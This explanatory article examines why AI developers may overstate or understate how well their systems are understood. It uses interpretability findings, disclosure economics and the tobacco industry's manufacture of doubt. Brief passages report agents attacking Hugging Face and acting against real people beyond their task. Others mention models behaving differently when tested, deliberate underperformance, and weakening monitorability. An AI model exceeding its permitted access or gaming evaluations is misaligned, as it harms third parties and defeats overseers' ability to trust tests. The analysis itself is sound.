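# Strategic incentives to overstate or understate how well AI systems are understood

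## What it means to say that an AI system is understood

People who build, sell, study, criticise and regulate artificial intelligence make claims about how well anyone understands it. A company may assure its customers that it knows what its product will do, while a campaigner tells a legislature that nobody knows. Courts, investors and officials act on such statements. Many of the people who make them gain or lose by what their listeners believe, so some have a reason to claim more knowledge than they have, and others a reason to claim less. A claim can still be true when the speaker benefits from it, so judging it requires looking at the evidence as well as the speaker's incentives.

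Different claims about how well an AI system is understood call for different evidence. Most current disputes are about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People who disagree about whether we understand these models are often talking about different parts of the same system.

### How a language model comes to be

A large language model takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which may be a word or a piece of one. It does this with a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic that multiplies numbers by the model's weights, adds up the results, and passes them on. A large model has billions of weights.

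Engineers write the code that defines this chain and the code that trains it. At the start the weights hold random values and the output is gibberish. The training program then feeds in a passage from a huge collection of text, lets the network compute its probabilities for the next word, and scores the result. The usual score is $L = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the word that actually came next. The score is close to zero when $p$ is close to 1, and it grows without limit as $p$ falls towards zero. Calculus yields, for every weight $w$, the rate at which $L$ would change if $w$ changed a little, and the program shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the score:

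$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size that the engineers choose. The program repeats the update over an enormous amount of text. Developers later apply similar updates to favour answers that people or other programs rate highly, which turns the text predictor into an assistant.

Nobody chooses a language model's final weights one by one. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge." Alex Mallen of the safety organisation Redwood Research told VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, that developers are "sort of growing" a model, and Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has used the same image. If a bank's ordinary software charges the wrong fee, a programmer can look for the faulty line of code,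 but there is no such line behind a language model's behaviour.

### Five things a person can know about a system

A person can know a lot or a little about each of five aspects of an AI system: its architecture and training method, its training data, its behaviour, its internal computations, and the design choices of the people who build and run it.

Developers know the architecture and the training method best because they wrote them. The OpenAI team, for instance, trained small models with an architecture similar to that of GPT-2, an early language model. The team knows that the vast majority of the weights in these models are zero because it forced them to be. As a result, each neuron (a unit that adds up its weighted inputs and passes on one number) has only a few dozen connections instead of thousands.

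Knowledge of the training data is patchier. A developer that keeps its archive can search it, but no one could read all of it. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) raises a typical question, which is whether a model that correctly names the capital of the state containing Dallas was trained on text that included that exact question and its answer. Searching the archive would show whether there was an exact match, but outsiders without the archive can only guess.

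Behaviour is what the system does with a given input, and developers learn about it by setting tasks and watching. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks by running commands and using other software) had a benchmark to solve but instead attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. Investigators could read the agents' actions and written reasoning without knowing which computations produced them. Tests also cover only a small fraction of the possible inputs. In addition, a model may recognise an evaluation and behave differently in it, according to a talk by the physicist Barak Shoshany that Henry (2026) describes in the blog post *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*.

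Internal computations are the steps a network takes between input and output, including the intermediate results it calculates and how it combines them. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from these steps, which the model's answers and explanations may not reveal. In an example from Anthropic, its model Claude correctly answers 36 + 59 with 95. Researchers who traced the calculation found two parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and another that determines its last digit. But when a user asks how it got the answer, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

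Researchers can disagree about what counts as explaining a computation. The OpenAI team used a demanding standard, which required finding a circuit, a small set of connections that is both sufficient (it still performs the task after researchers remove the rest of the model) and necessary (the model fails at the task without it). They met this standard for the simple task of choosing the right closing quotation mark, but only partly explained more complicated behaviours.

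People decide what an AI system may connect to, which answers its training rewards, what to log and when to release the system. These design choices involve no machine learning. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests advanced models before release. In one of its cyber evaluations in 2026, AI agents acted against real people, which was outside the scope of their task. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that staff had given the agents internet access to mirror the tools an attacker would have. Why the agents used the access as they did may be a hard question about their internal computations, but the people who granted the access know why the agents had it.

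### "We know how it works" and "nobody knows how it works"

The claims that an AI system is understood and that it is not can both be true. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), a paper by Anthropic researchers, says "We understand the math of the trained network exactly", but adds that they do not understand why that math results in the behaviour they see. They know the architecture, down to the arithmetic of each neuron, but not the computations that the arithmetic adds up to.

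In a lecture, Shoshany asked the audience which groups, from computer scientists to employees of the big AI companies, "fully understand" how modern AI works. The answer on his slide was no one. Henry gave a talk the same day arguing that AI is not a black box, but he still accepted Shoshany's answer. He reasons that a person who holds a model's weights can read its internal state layer by layer, but that there is no mature science of what the readings mean. He compares this to the worm *C. elegans*, where biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of its 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what the wiring does.

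The comparison is a blogger's illustration and proves nothing about language models, but it shows how much the answers to such questions depend on the word "fully." Hardly any complex object is fully understood, so a "no" could mean that people understand nearly everything about it or nearly nothing.

### Where opacity comes from

A system is opaque to a person who cannot follow its workings, whatever the reason. The same system can therefore be opaque to one person and clear to another. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016), a widely used analysis, distinguishes three sources of opacity in systems that classify and rank people or messages, such as spam filters and credit scoring: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, lack of technical expertise, and the character and scale of machine learning itself.

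When a bank's scoring system turns down a loan applicant, there are several reasons the applicant might not understand why. The bank may know the reason but keep it secret. It may publish the code, but the applicant may not have the expertise to read it. Or the bank's own engineers may be unable to explain the score, even though they can see every weight. This last problem is inherent opacity, which remains even for an expert with full access because no one has yet explained the system's computations.

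The limits of expertise and the inherent complexity of a system overlap. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, build on Burrell and point out that a competent expert who could follow any single part of a network may be unable to follow the whole, because it has too many parts and because a new version may replace it within weeks. They call this opacity in practice, and distinguish it from opacity in principle, where no human, whether user or developer, can understand the system. The Hugging Face attack is an example of opacity in practice. VandeHei and Allen report that the record of what the agents had done was so large that outside investigators had to "heavily delegate" its analysis to AI agents that the investigators themselves described as often unreliable. Wood and Rebera hold that virtually all systems trained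 on large datasets are opaque both in practice and in principle. The claim about opacity in principle may go too far, at least if "in principle" suggests a permanent barrier, because one of the causes they list is mathematics that nobody knows *yet*, and research can remove that cause.

Burrell's three sources don't cover chosen ignorance, which is not knowing something because one decided not to test or record it. Suppose the bank decided never to compare its refusal rates for men and women. It isn't keeping a secret, because it has no figure to withhold. Its staff have the skill to make the comparison, which requires only a count of decisions and no insight into the network. Such a decision can be innocent, since tests take time and money and no developer can run all of them. After its incident, the AI Security Institute introduced real-time monitoring of evaluations. An organisation that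 decides to do without such monitoring, even if only because of cost, will learn what an agent did only afterwards, if at all.

The distinction matters because each source of opacity has a different remedy. Disclosure ends secrecy, training or hiring an expert makes up for missing skill, and chosen ignorance ends when someone runs the skipped test. Only inherent opacity requires scientific progress to resolve, and publishing a model's weights does not reduce it.

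### Overstating, understating, lying and honest error

Someone overstates how well an AI system is understood when they claim more knowledge of it than the available evidence supports, and understates it when they claim less than they have or could readily obtain. Outsiders can often check for overstatement by asking to see the evidence. Understatement is harder to detect because outsiders would have to know what the speaker knows, and that may be in files that nobody else has read.

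The word "readily" requires some judgement. A bank could count its refusals in an afternoon, but tracing a language model's computations is harder. In 2025, Anthropic estimated that this took a few hours of human work for a prompt of only tens of words, and its method captured only a fraction of the computation. A developer is therefore not understating how well it understands its model when it says it cannot explain a long chain of reasoning step by step, but it probably is when it says it cannot tell how often the model gives wrong answers to a standard set of questions.

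Neither definition depends on whether the claim is true or what the speaker believes. Somebody who announced, before any researcher had looked, that Claude adds numbers along two parallel paths would have been right, but would still have overstated what they knew. Overstating and understating also differ from lying, which is asserting something one believes to be false in order to deceive. A founder who sincerely thinks that a few good test results prove a model safe overstates without lying. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for what people say when they do not care whether it is true. Such speakers will often overstate, and a search for deliberate falsehoods would miss it.

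An honest error is a mistake that was reasonable given the evidence at the time. Anthropic's researchers guessed that Claude writes rhyming verse word by word, without much forethought until the end of the line. They set out to show that it does not plan ahead, but found that it chooses a rhyme first and writes the line towards it. Publishing their guess as an established finding would have been an overstatement even if the experiment had confirmed it. A fair judge therefore measures a claim against the evidence available when it was made and the aspect of the system it was about. "We know how our system works" may be accurate about architecture but a gross overstatement about internal computations, so nobody can judge it until the speaker says which is meant.

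### The state of knowledge at the end of 2026

Developers openly acknowledge large gaps in their understanding. In September 2026, the day after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, VandeHei and Allen reported that the people who build the most advanced systems admit they cannot fully control them because they do not fully understand them. The gaps they list fall under two of the five items: how the models arrive at their outputs, and what they can do when working on their own alongside other agents. Every leading developer now has a team working out what its own models are doing. VandeHei and Allen also quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, writing that "no one fully understands the consequences" of increasingly capable AI. His statement is about effects on the world, so it does not count as an admission about the inside of a model.

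The companies' technical publications are more specific. Anthropic wrote in March 2025 that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do". OpenAI's paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) opens by stating that "we still understand very little about how they work", and adds that large parts of even the team's small, simplified models remain uninterpreted.

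Researchers disagree sharply about how much of AI systems they understand. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons even in very large models, though he called this a working hypothesis. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center responded that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of press coverage. The two claims differ less in substance than in tone, because they measure different things. Knowing what a neuron responds to only labels one part of a model. Explaining why the model gave a particular answer also requires knowing how thousands of parts combined to produce it, and Cammarata concedes that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question. His hypothesis could therefore be correct and still leave most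 behaviour unexplained.

A separate problem for knowledge of behaviour is that people might find AI systems harder to oversee as the technology develops. The AI Security Institute warned of this in May 2026 in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 25 expert interviews, a literature review and internal analysis. In December the institute followed it with *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which reports the institute's own tests of whether new models are monitorable, meaning that an overseer can catch them when they do something undesirable. It found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. It also states that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended.

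The December results are stronger evidence than the May forecast because they rest on measurement, while the earlier report relied on expert opinion. They also mean that understanding does not rise or fall as a whole, since interpretability researchers may explain more of a model's computations while overseers become less able to tell what the next model is doing. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many of the monitoring techniques that overseers use are new, and that researchers have a poor grasp of how well they work and where they fail.

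## How a claim of ignorance can conceal knowledge

Developers are ignorant of much of what goes on inside their models, so a false claim of ignorance is easy to believe. A company whose tests have found something alarming can say that nobody understands these systems and sound just like a company that never ran the tests. Economists have studied sellers in this position since about 1980, mostly with diamonds, shares and consumer products in mind. Their work shows when buyers can infer from a seller's silence that it is hiding bad news, and when they can't.

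### When silence gives the seller away

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from a box's size that it holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague but cannot lie, because anyone can open the box afterwards. If the label reads "at least six apples," buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, they conclude that a box with no label is empty. The seller foresees this and prints the true number, even when it is low.

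In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. If the buyer can tell that something is missing, the buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that anything withheld is very unfavourable. The salesman then does best to reveal everything.

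Economists call this unravelling, because sellers give up their silence in turn, starting with those whose products are safest. For example, products' safety might be spread evenly from 0 (the worst) to 1 (the best), with buyers paying according to the safety they expect. If all sellers kept quiet, buyers would expect the average, 0.5. Every seller above 0.5 would then earn more by disclosing their product's safety, which would lower the average among the silent sellers to 0.25. Those above 0.25 would then disclose too, and so on, until only the seller of the worst product stayed silent.

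For this to work, buyers must be able to check what the seller discloses, disclosure must be cheap, and everyone must know that the seller is informed. If these conditions held for AI developers, all of them would publish their test results without being legally required to, but not all do. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to developers' safety policies, cites a finding from the Foundation Model Transparency Index that developers' transparency improved at first and then declined. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one policy under which the developer decides what to tell governments about a dangerous model and does not commit to publishing its evaluation reports when it releases a model.

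### How an informed firm passes for an ignorant one

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold facts, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing what the firm will earn. One answer is that outsiders are unsure whether the manager has any information, and a manager who has none cannot prove it. A manager with bad news can therefore keep quiet and pass for one who has no information.

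Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, written for students at Stanford, sets out the general version of the model. The model has an exact solution when product safety is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose a firm knows the safety $x$ of its product with probability $q$. An informed firm can publish the true figure or say nothing, while an uninformed firm can only say nothing. Because an informed firm wants to hide bad figures, it publishes only when $x$ is above some threshold $t$.

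Buyers who hear nothing may be dealing with either kind of firm. The uninformed make up a share $1-q$ of all firms, and their products have an average safety of $\tfrac12$. The informed firms with something to hide make up a share $qt$, and their products average $\tfrac{t}{2}$. The safety that buyers expect from a silent firm is therefore

$$E[x \mid \text{silence}] = \frac{(1-q)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + qt\cdot\tfrac{t}{2}}{(1-q) + qt}$$

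A firm whose product lies exactly at the threshold gains nothing by publishing and nothing by hiding, so this expression must equal $t$. Multiplying out gives

$$q t^2 + 2(1-q)\,t - (1-q) = 0$$

and, writing $s$ for $\sqrt{1-q}$, the positive solution is

$$t = \frac{s - s^2}{1 - s^2} = \frac{s}{1+s}$$

The share of all firms that stay silent, $(1-q)+qt$, equals $s$, and the share of silent firms that are hiding something is $1-s$.

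| Chance that a firm is informed ($q$) | Safety below which an informed firm hides the result ($t$) | Share of all firms that stay silent | Share of silent firms that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |

If one firm in a hundred is ignorant, the informed firms can conceal the worst 9% of results. If half are ignorant, the informed firms can conceal the worst 41%, which is most of the below-average results. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) describes the informed firms as riding on the coattails of those that do not know.

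A general belief that "nobody understands these systems" should have the same effect as a low $q$ and let each informed AI firm hide more, though this is an inference from a model built for other markets. The last column of the table also shows that where ignorance is common, most of those who claim it are telling the truth, which limits what anyone can conclude about a particular firm.

The model also assumes that buyers know the true value of $q$. Suppose that 90% of firms are informed but buyers, having heard that nobody understands AI, believe that only half are. Buyers will value a silent firm's product at 0.41, and informed firms will stay silent if their product's safety is below that. The true average safety of the silent firms' products is then 0.27, so buyers overpay by about 50%.

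This matters for AI because developers know much more about some aspects of a system than about others. Hardly anyone can trace the computations behind a long answer from a large model, so $q$ is close to zero for those computations. But $q$ should be close to one for how often the model fails a standard test, since the developer has almost certainly run the test. A listener who applies "nobody understands these systems" to both lets the developer plead ignorance of the test results, when that excuse is valid only for the computations.

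Polinsky and Shavell argue that an ignorant firm cannot simply prove its ignorance, because an auditor it hires cannot find out whether it has the information. The state, by contrast, can issue subpoenas and compel people to testify under oath. Outside assessors now work inside some AI companies, but this helps the public only if their findings are made public. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot learn what the evaluators found from an announcement that a review took place.

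Outsiders can put pressure on a firm just by knowing that it has a test result, even if they haven't seen the result. In Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, the threshold below which a firm withholds news falls steadily as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has received information. A firm's later behavior may also reveal what it knew. Jung and Kwon's (1988) *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* suggests watching how managers respond when investors learn bad news from another source. If the managers then release figures showing that things are less bad than investors feared, they probably had the figures all along. An AI developer that said it could not estimate a failure rate, then published one within days of an accident, would invite the same suspicion, though it might have run the test in between.

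Penalties for concealment can make it more common. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who owes buyers damages if someone later discovers that the seller withheld an estimate, and finds that the seller discloses less often as the damages rise. The equations in Dye's 2015 draft show how this can happen. The damages go to the buyers, so they will pay a silent seller more because they might be compensated later, which makes silence more attractive. The draft limits its main analysis to cases where the seller's expected damages are smaller than the buyer's overpayment. A fine paid to the state would not raise the price buyers pay a silent seller in this way.

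### Choosing not to find out

In Dye's original model, luck determines whether a firm is informed. Real firms choose which tests to run, and Polinsky and Shavell added that choice. In their model, a firm can pay to learn how much harm its product causes. One rule lets the firm keep the results private. The other requires it to publish whatever it learns but doesn't require it to learn anything.

The worked example shows how the second rule affects testing. Suppose first that disclosure is voluntary and buyers believe half of the firms have tested, so a silent firm's product sells for 0.41. An untested firm gets that price. A firm that tests gets the true value when it is above 0.41 and 0.41 otherwise, for an average of 0.59. The test is worth about 0.17 to the firm, before subtracting its cost.

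Now suppose the law requires firms to publish any result they have, and firms obey. Buyers who see no result can infer that the firm never tested, so they pay the average, 0.5. A firm that tests gets the true value of its product, which also averages 0.5. Testing therefore doesn't raise the price a firm can expect, and a firm that has to pay for the test will skip it. The disclosure rule makes ignorance more attractive because firms can no longer hide bad results, and buyers no longer suspect firms without results of hiding them.

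In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, a test keeps some value under mandatory disclosure because a firm that knows its product's risk can set a better price, but that value is always lower than under voluntary disclosure. A duty to disclose can do good or harm overall, because it makes better use of what firms know but reduces how much they know, and either effect can be larger. A government could avoid this problem if it could also require the right tests, but actual testing rules leave gaps. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and do not require them to test how long the brake cables last.

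Economists disagree about how serious the loss of testing is. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that sellers should have a duty to disclose. He argued that voluntary disclosure gives too much incentive to acquire information, some of which helps its owner get a better price without making anything more valuable. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* replies that this conclusion depends on buyer and seller starting out equally informed. When owners know more than buyers before they investigate, mandatory disclosure no longer gives the best possible outcome. AI developers are surely in that position, because they watch a model throughout its training before deciding which formal tests to run.

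A firm can also run a test that reveals very little. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, found that when sellers choose their own tests, simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market. An AI company that reports only that its model stayed below a danger threshold has released a true and checkable fact, but readers cannot tell whether the model barely passed. If the company designed the test to return only pass or fail, it may not know either.

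In *Exposure to the Unexpected, Duty of Disclosure, and Contract Design*, Pavan and Tirole (2023) found that parties who secretly gather information before writing a contract tend to gather about as much as others expect them to. If something similar holds for AI, a company has less reason to find out how its system will behave when customers assume that nobody can know.

Some firms are ignorant without choosing to be. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) studied 35 developers of AI agents and found that they had little specific guidance and relied on their own judgement to identify risks. They were good at spotting dangers closely tied to their product's purpose, but worse at anticipating wider harms to society. These developers often hadn't thought of the questions they left unanswered, whereas economic models tend to assume that a firm knows which question it is declining to answer.

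### Claims that the audience cannot check

The apple seller could not lie because buyers could count the apples. Grossman contrasts this with a doctor who announces, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world." Nobody can check that statement, mainly because it doesn't specify what "best" means. An unqualified "We understand our system" has the same problem because it leaves "understand" undefined. In Grossman's model, buyers treat a claim that the seller won't guarantee as if the seller had said nothing.

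If all customers reasoned like that, overstating would be pointless, but in several models some do not. In *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, a small fraction of consumers are naively optimistic and always buy as if the product were very safe. Their presence raises profits for makers of safe and unsafe products alike, and gives firms less reason to disclose anything. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, found that disclosure also becomes less likely when more consumers are unaware that a product might have bad effects, because the firm does not want to alert them. According to *The Dog that Did Not Bark*, investors can make a related mistake by treating silence as better news than it is, and firms disclose less when share prices reflect that mistake.

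Grossman's remedy for claims that nobody can check is a warranty. The quality of a car's construction is hard to describe or verify, but anyone can see when the car breaks down. A maker who is confident in the car can therefore promise to pay for breakdowns. An AI company could likewise promise to compensate customers when its system fails in a specified way. Such a promise is evidence of what the company expects the system to do. It is much weaker evidence of what the company knows about the system's internal computations, since a firm can count failures and price them without being able to explain them.

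Some customers may also defer more to a system they can't understand. In *Attribution and Persuasion*, Li, Li and colleagues modelled a professional, such as a radiologist, whose diagnosis differs from an AI system's. The system may have detected something on the scan that the radiologist missed, or it may have weighed the same findings differently. A radiologist who can see the system's reasons knows which of these happened, and will often overrule the system if the difference is only one of judgement. A radiologist who sees only the verdict has to allow for having missed something, and so is more likely to accept it. The result is theoretical, but it means a seller doesn't always gain by claiming its product is well understood.

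### Customers and courts

The models described so far have one audience, but an AI company has several, and they reward different claims. A hospital buying a diagnostic system wants to hear that the maker knows how it will behave. If a patient is later harmed, a court may ask whether the harm was foreseeable, meaning that the maker could reasonably have anticipated it, and the knowledge that helped sell the system then counts against the company.

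Economists have studied a similar conflict in firms that want to impress investors without attracting competitors. Smith describes a 1990 model by Darrough and Stoughton in which good news raises a firm's share price but also tempts a competitor to enter its market. If the competitor would probably enter anyway, the firm discloses everything. If silence might keep the competitor out, the firm may withhold good news. Wagenhofer's model from the same year has equilibria in which the firm discloses only moderate results, because bad results lower the share price and very good ones provoke an opponent.

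Suppose an AI company would earn $10 million of extra profit by claiming to understand its system, whether or not it does, and that in a lawsuit the claim would add $200 million to the damages. If the chance of such a lawsuit is 2%, the expected cost is $4 million and the company gains by making the claim. If the chance is 10%, the expected cost is $20 million and the company does better to sound modest.

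A company would benefit most from claiming to understand its AI system when selling it and claiming ignorance when sued. That is difficult when a court can read its marketing, and internal documents can be even more damaging. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal analysis of responsibility for AI systems, describes a case in which a court relied on internal cost-benefit analyses, the "Pinto Memos", as evidence that a car maker knew of the risks of its fuel system. A company that fears such evidence has a reason to leave risks untested or unrecorded. But the same paper quotes a decision that treats sellers as knowing whatever reasonable testing would reveal. Where courts apply that rule, skipping an obvious test doesn't help the company in a lawsuit, though it may still help with customers.

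The conflict also depends on the liability rule. Polinsky and Shavell compare negligence, where a firm pays for harm only if it took too little care, with strict liability, where it pays however careful it was. Under negligence, firms in their model take the required care and so are never liable, which gives them the same reasons to test and disclose as they would have with no liability. Under strict liability, a firm pays the same damages whether or not it knew of the risk. Claiming ignorance therefore saves it nothing, and it gains from learning the risk because it can then set the right price.

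A company can sound confident to customers and humble in court without contradicting itself. For example, it might tell a hospital that its system misses 2% of strokes, which is a claim about behaviour, and tell a court that nobody could have predicted which patients would be affected, which is a claim about individual computations. But if the company told the court that it could not have foreseen missed strokes at all, it would be understating what it knew.

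### Where the models fit AI badly

Most of these models assume that a firm either has the information or does not. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang 2019) gives an example closer to AI, in which a new hedge fund trades privately before it takes outside money. Investors do not know when the private trading began, so even a long record might omit an earlier, worse period. Similarly, when an AI developer publishes a hundred test results, readers cannot know whether it ran more tests. Firms can also disclose facts in a form that few people can follow. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* finds that the classical theory, in which firms with better news choose the more informative format, does not readily explain the complexity of managers' reports.

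The disclosure models treat disclosed evidence as proof, but an AI test result is weaker evidence. It is useful only if the system behaves the same way after release, and *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) warns that an advanced system might deliberately underperform to hide what it can do. Even if a developer publishes all its evidence, both the developer and its audience may remain unsure how safe the product is.

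A firm may also stay silent for reasons other than ignorance or bad news. Detailed results may help competitors, and some could help attackers. In Smith's models of costly disclosure, even a firm that everyone knows to be informed will hide a result unless publishing gains it more than the cost $c$. If safety is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, the firm hides results below a threshold of $t = 2c$. A cost of 0.12 gives a threshold of 0.24, the same threshold as a one-in-ten chance that the firm is ignorant. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that the two explanations are versions of a single model, in which an ignorant firm is one whose disclosure cost is infinite. Outsiders who see only that a developer has published nothing can't tell which explanation applies.

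The models also do badly at explaining why firms volunteer bad news. Bertomeu and colleagues found a substantial number of negative surprises in managers' voluntary earnings forecasts, which the classical models rule out. Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for candour, or may fear being sued if they stay silent. AI developers go further and say they do not understand their own products. But in Dye's model, an ignorant firm gains nothing by saying so, because nobody can verify the claim.

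## How other industries misrepresented what was known, and whether AI is similar

Economic models can show that a firm would profit by pretending to know less than it does, but not that any firm has done so. The best evidence that firms do this comes from the cigarette industry, because lawsuits and leaks made the companies' files public. Historians can now compare what the companies knew in a given year with what they told the public that year.

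### The cigarette companies

In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the world's most widely circulated publication, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". By late 1953 researchers had published at least five studies of patients that linked smoking to lung cancer. That December, a team led by Ernst Wynder reported that 58% of mice painted with cigarette tar had developed cancerous tumours. Cigarette sales and tobacco companies' share prices fell.

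The US Department of Justice's *United States' Written Direct Examination of Allan M. Brandt, Ph.D* gives a detailed account of what the companies did next. Brandt, a Harvard historian, testified for the government in a fraud case against the industry, but he quotes the companies' own papers at length.

On 14 December 1953 the heads of every major cigarette company except Liggett, which declined, met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They had stopped meeting as a group in 1939, after a conviction for price fixing, and now risked another antitrust case. The executives wanted a committee for "public information", and they hired John Hill's public relations firm, Hill and Knowlton. Hill thought a campaign that merely called the harms of smoking unproven might look self-interested, so he advised them to sponsor research. Two weeks later they approved the Tobacco Industry Research Committee.

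In January 1954 the committee placed "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in 448 newspapers. In it, the companies said they believed their products were "not injurious to health" and promised to support research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". Later that year the committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet, *A Scientific Perspective on the Cigarette Controversy*, which stressed the favourable research and questioned the rest. *The Parrot and the Igloo* quotes a count by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway of 176,800 American doctors and 15,000 further copies.

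The committee funded real science, and by 1986 its successor could cite $130 million in grants and nearly 2,600 papers. But most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of smoking, according to *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), which compares the tobacco and technology industries. Brandt describes a programme centred on the basic biology of cancer, with a chairman who had just retired as head of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson and a legal committee that watched for liability. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* recounts that sugar companies had set up their own research body in 1943, and that the tobacco committee hired that body's first scientific director in 1954.

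The companies' own chemists were finding evidence for what the companies denied in public. In February 1953 Claude Teague of R.J. Reynolds reviewed the published research and concluded that clinical data tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1956 his colleague Alan Rodgman isolated several cancer-causing compounds from the smoke of ordinary Camels and wrote that the company needed a way to remove them. One was benzpyrene, which outside scientists did not isolate from smoke with comparable certainty until 1959. By then Rodgman had characterised about thirty compounds of this type, including three that outside scientists had not reported.

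SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* reproduces part of the most famous internal document, a later Brown & Williamson paper from 1969 about using cigarette advertisements to answer critics. It contains the line "Doubt is our product" and explains that doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. This is doubt manufacturing, an organised effort to make a well-supported finding look uncertain, usually to delay regulation or defeat lawsuits. The same passage refers to putting across "the real facts about smoking and health", so its author may have believed some of the industry's case, though the strategy would have worked either way.

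In the fraud case, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, Kessler (2006) found that the companies had devised a scheme to defraud smokers in most, but not all, of the areas the government alleged. The companies had argued in Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005) that the pledges in the Frank Statement were not false when they made them. Brandt testified that a substantial scientific consensus about lung cancer already existed in the 1950s. Kessler was more cautious and dated the consensus to the US Surgeon General's report of 1964. She still held that the companies' denials of the link were false as early as the 1950s, because they had acknowledged it in internal documents. A company can therefore misrepresent what it knows while scientists in general are still undecided.

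The tobacco industry's internal documents took decades to come out. According to UC Press' *The Cigarette Papers*, an anonymous source who called himself "Mr. Butts" sent 4,000 pages of Brown & Williamson's papers to Stanton Glantz, a professor in San Francisco, in May 1994. More followed through litigation, and the UCSF Industry Documents Library now holds 14 million documents. The documents led researchers to reinterpret even the industry's cooperative gestures. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a 1989 planning document showed that companies knew their voluntary marketing agreements were ineffective and promoted them to head off binding rules and gain access to governments.

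### How true results can mislead

Much of the research that the tobacco committee promoted was genuine work by independent scientists. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, asked whether publicising such work could mislead policymakers on its own, without fraud or bad experiments. History alone can't settle this, since smoking was deeply rooted in American life and the companies also gave money to politicians. So they built a simulation that they could run with or without a propagandist.

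In the simulation, scientists choose between two actions, such as two medical treatments. Action A works half the time, and everyone knows it. Action B is slightly better, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse than A. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief in B. In every round, those who favour B try it several times, share the results with the colleagues they are connected to, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Policymakers run no experiments, but start out sceptical of B and hear from some of the scientists. The propagandist sees all the results and forwards to every policymaker only those in which B failed more often than it succeeded.

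Suppose that B really works 55% of the time, and that the rival hypothesis is 45%. After a scientist reports $s$ successes and $f$ failures, Bayes' rule changes a listener's odds that B is better as follows:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right)^{s-f}$$

A policymaker's belief about B depends only on the surplus of successes over failures in the results they see. A scientist who tries B ten times gets 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures on average, a surplus of one. But in 26% of such experiments, failures outnumber successes by chance, and the surplus in those averages about minus three. If 20 scientists test B, roughly five get such a result in each round, and the propagandist forwards all five. A policymaker who listens to ten scientists therefore sees an average surplus of ten from them and about minus 16 from the propagandist, and over many rounds becomes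 nearly certain of something false. The policymaker would have to listen to at least 16 of the 20 scientists to move towards the truth.

Larger experiments leave the propagandist less to work with. The same arithmetic gives these results for 20 scientists:

| Trials in each experiment | Experiments that point the wrong way | Scientists a policymaker must hear from |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 16 |
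| 100 | 13% | 2 |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | 1 |

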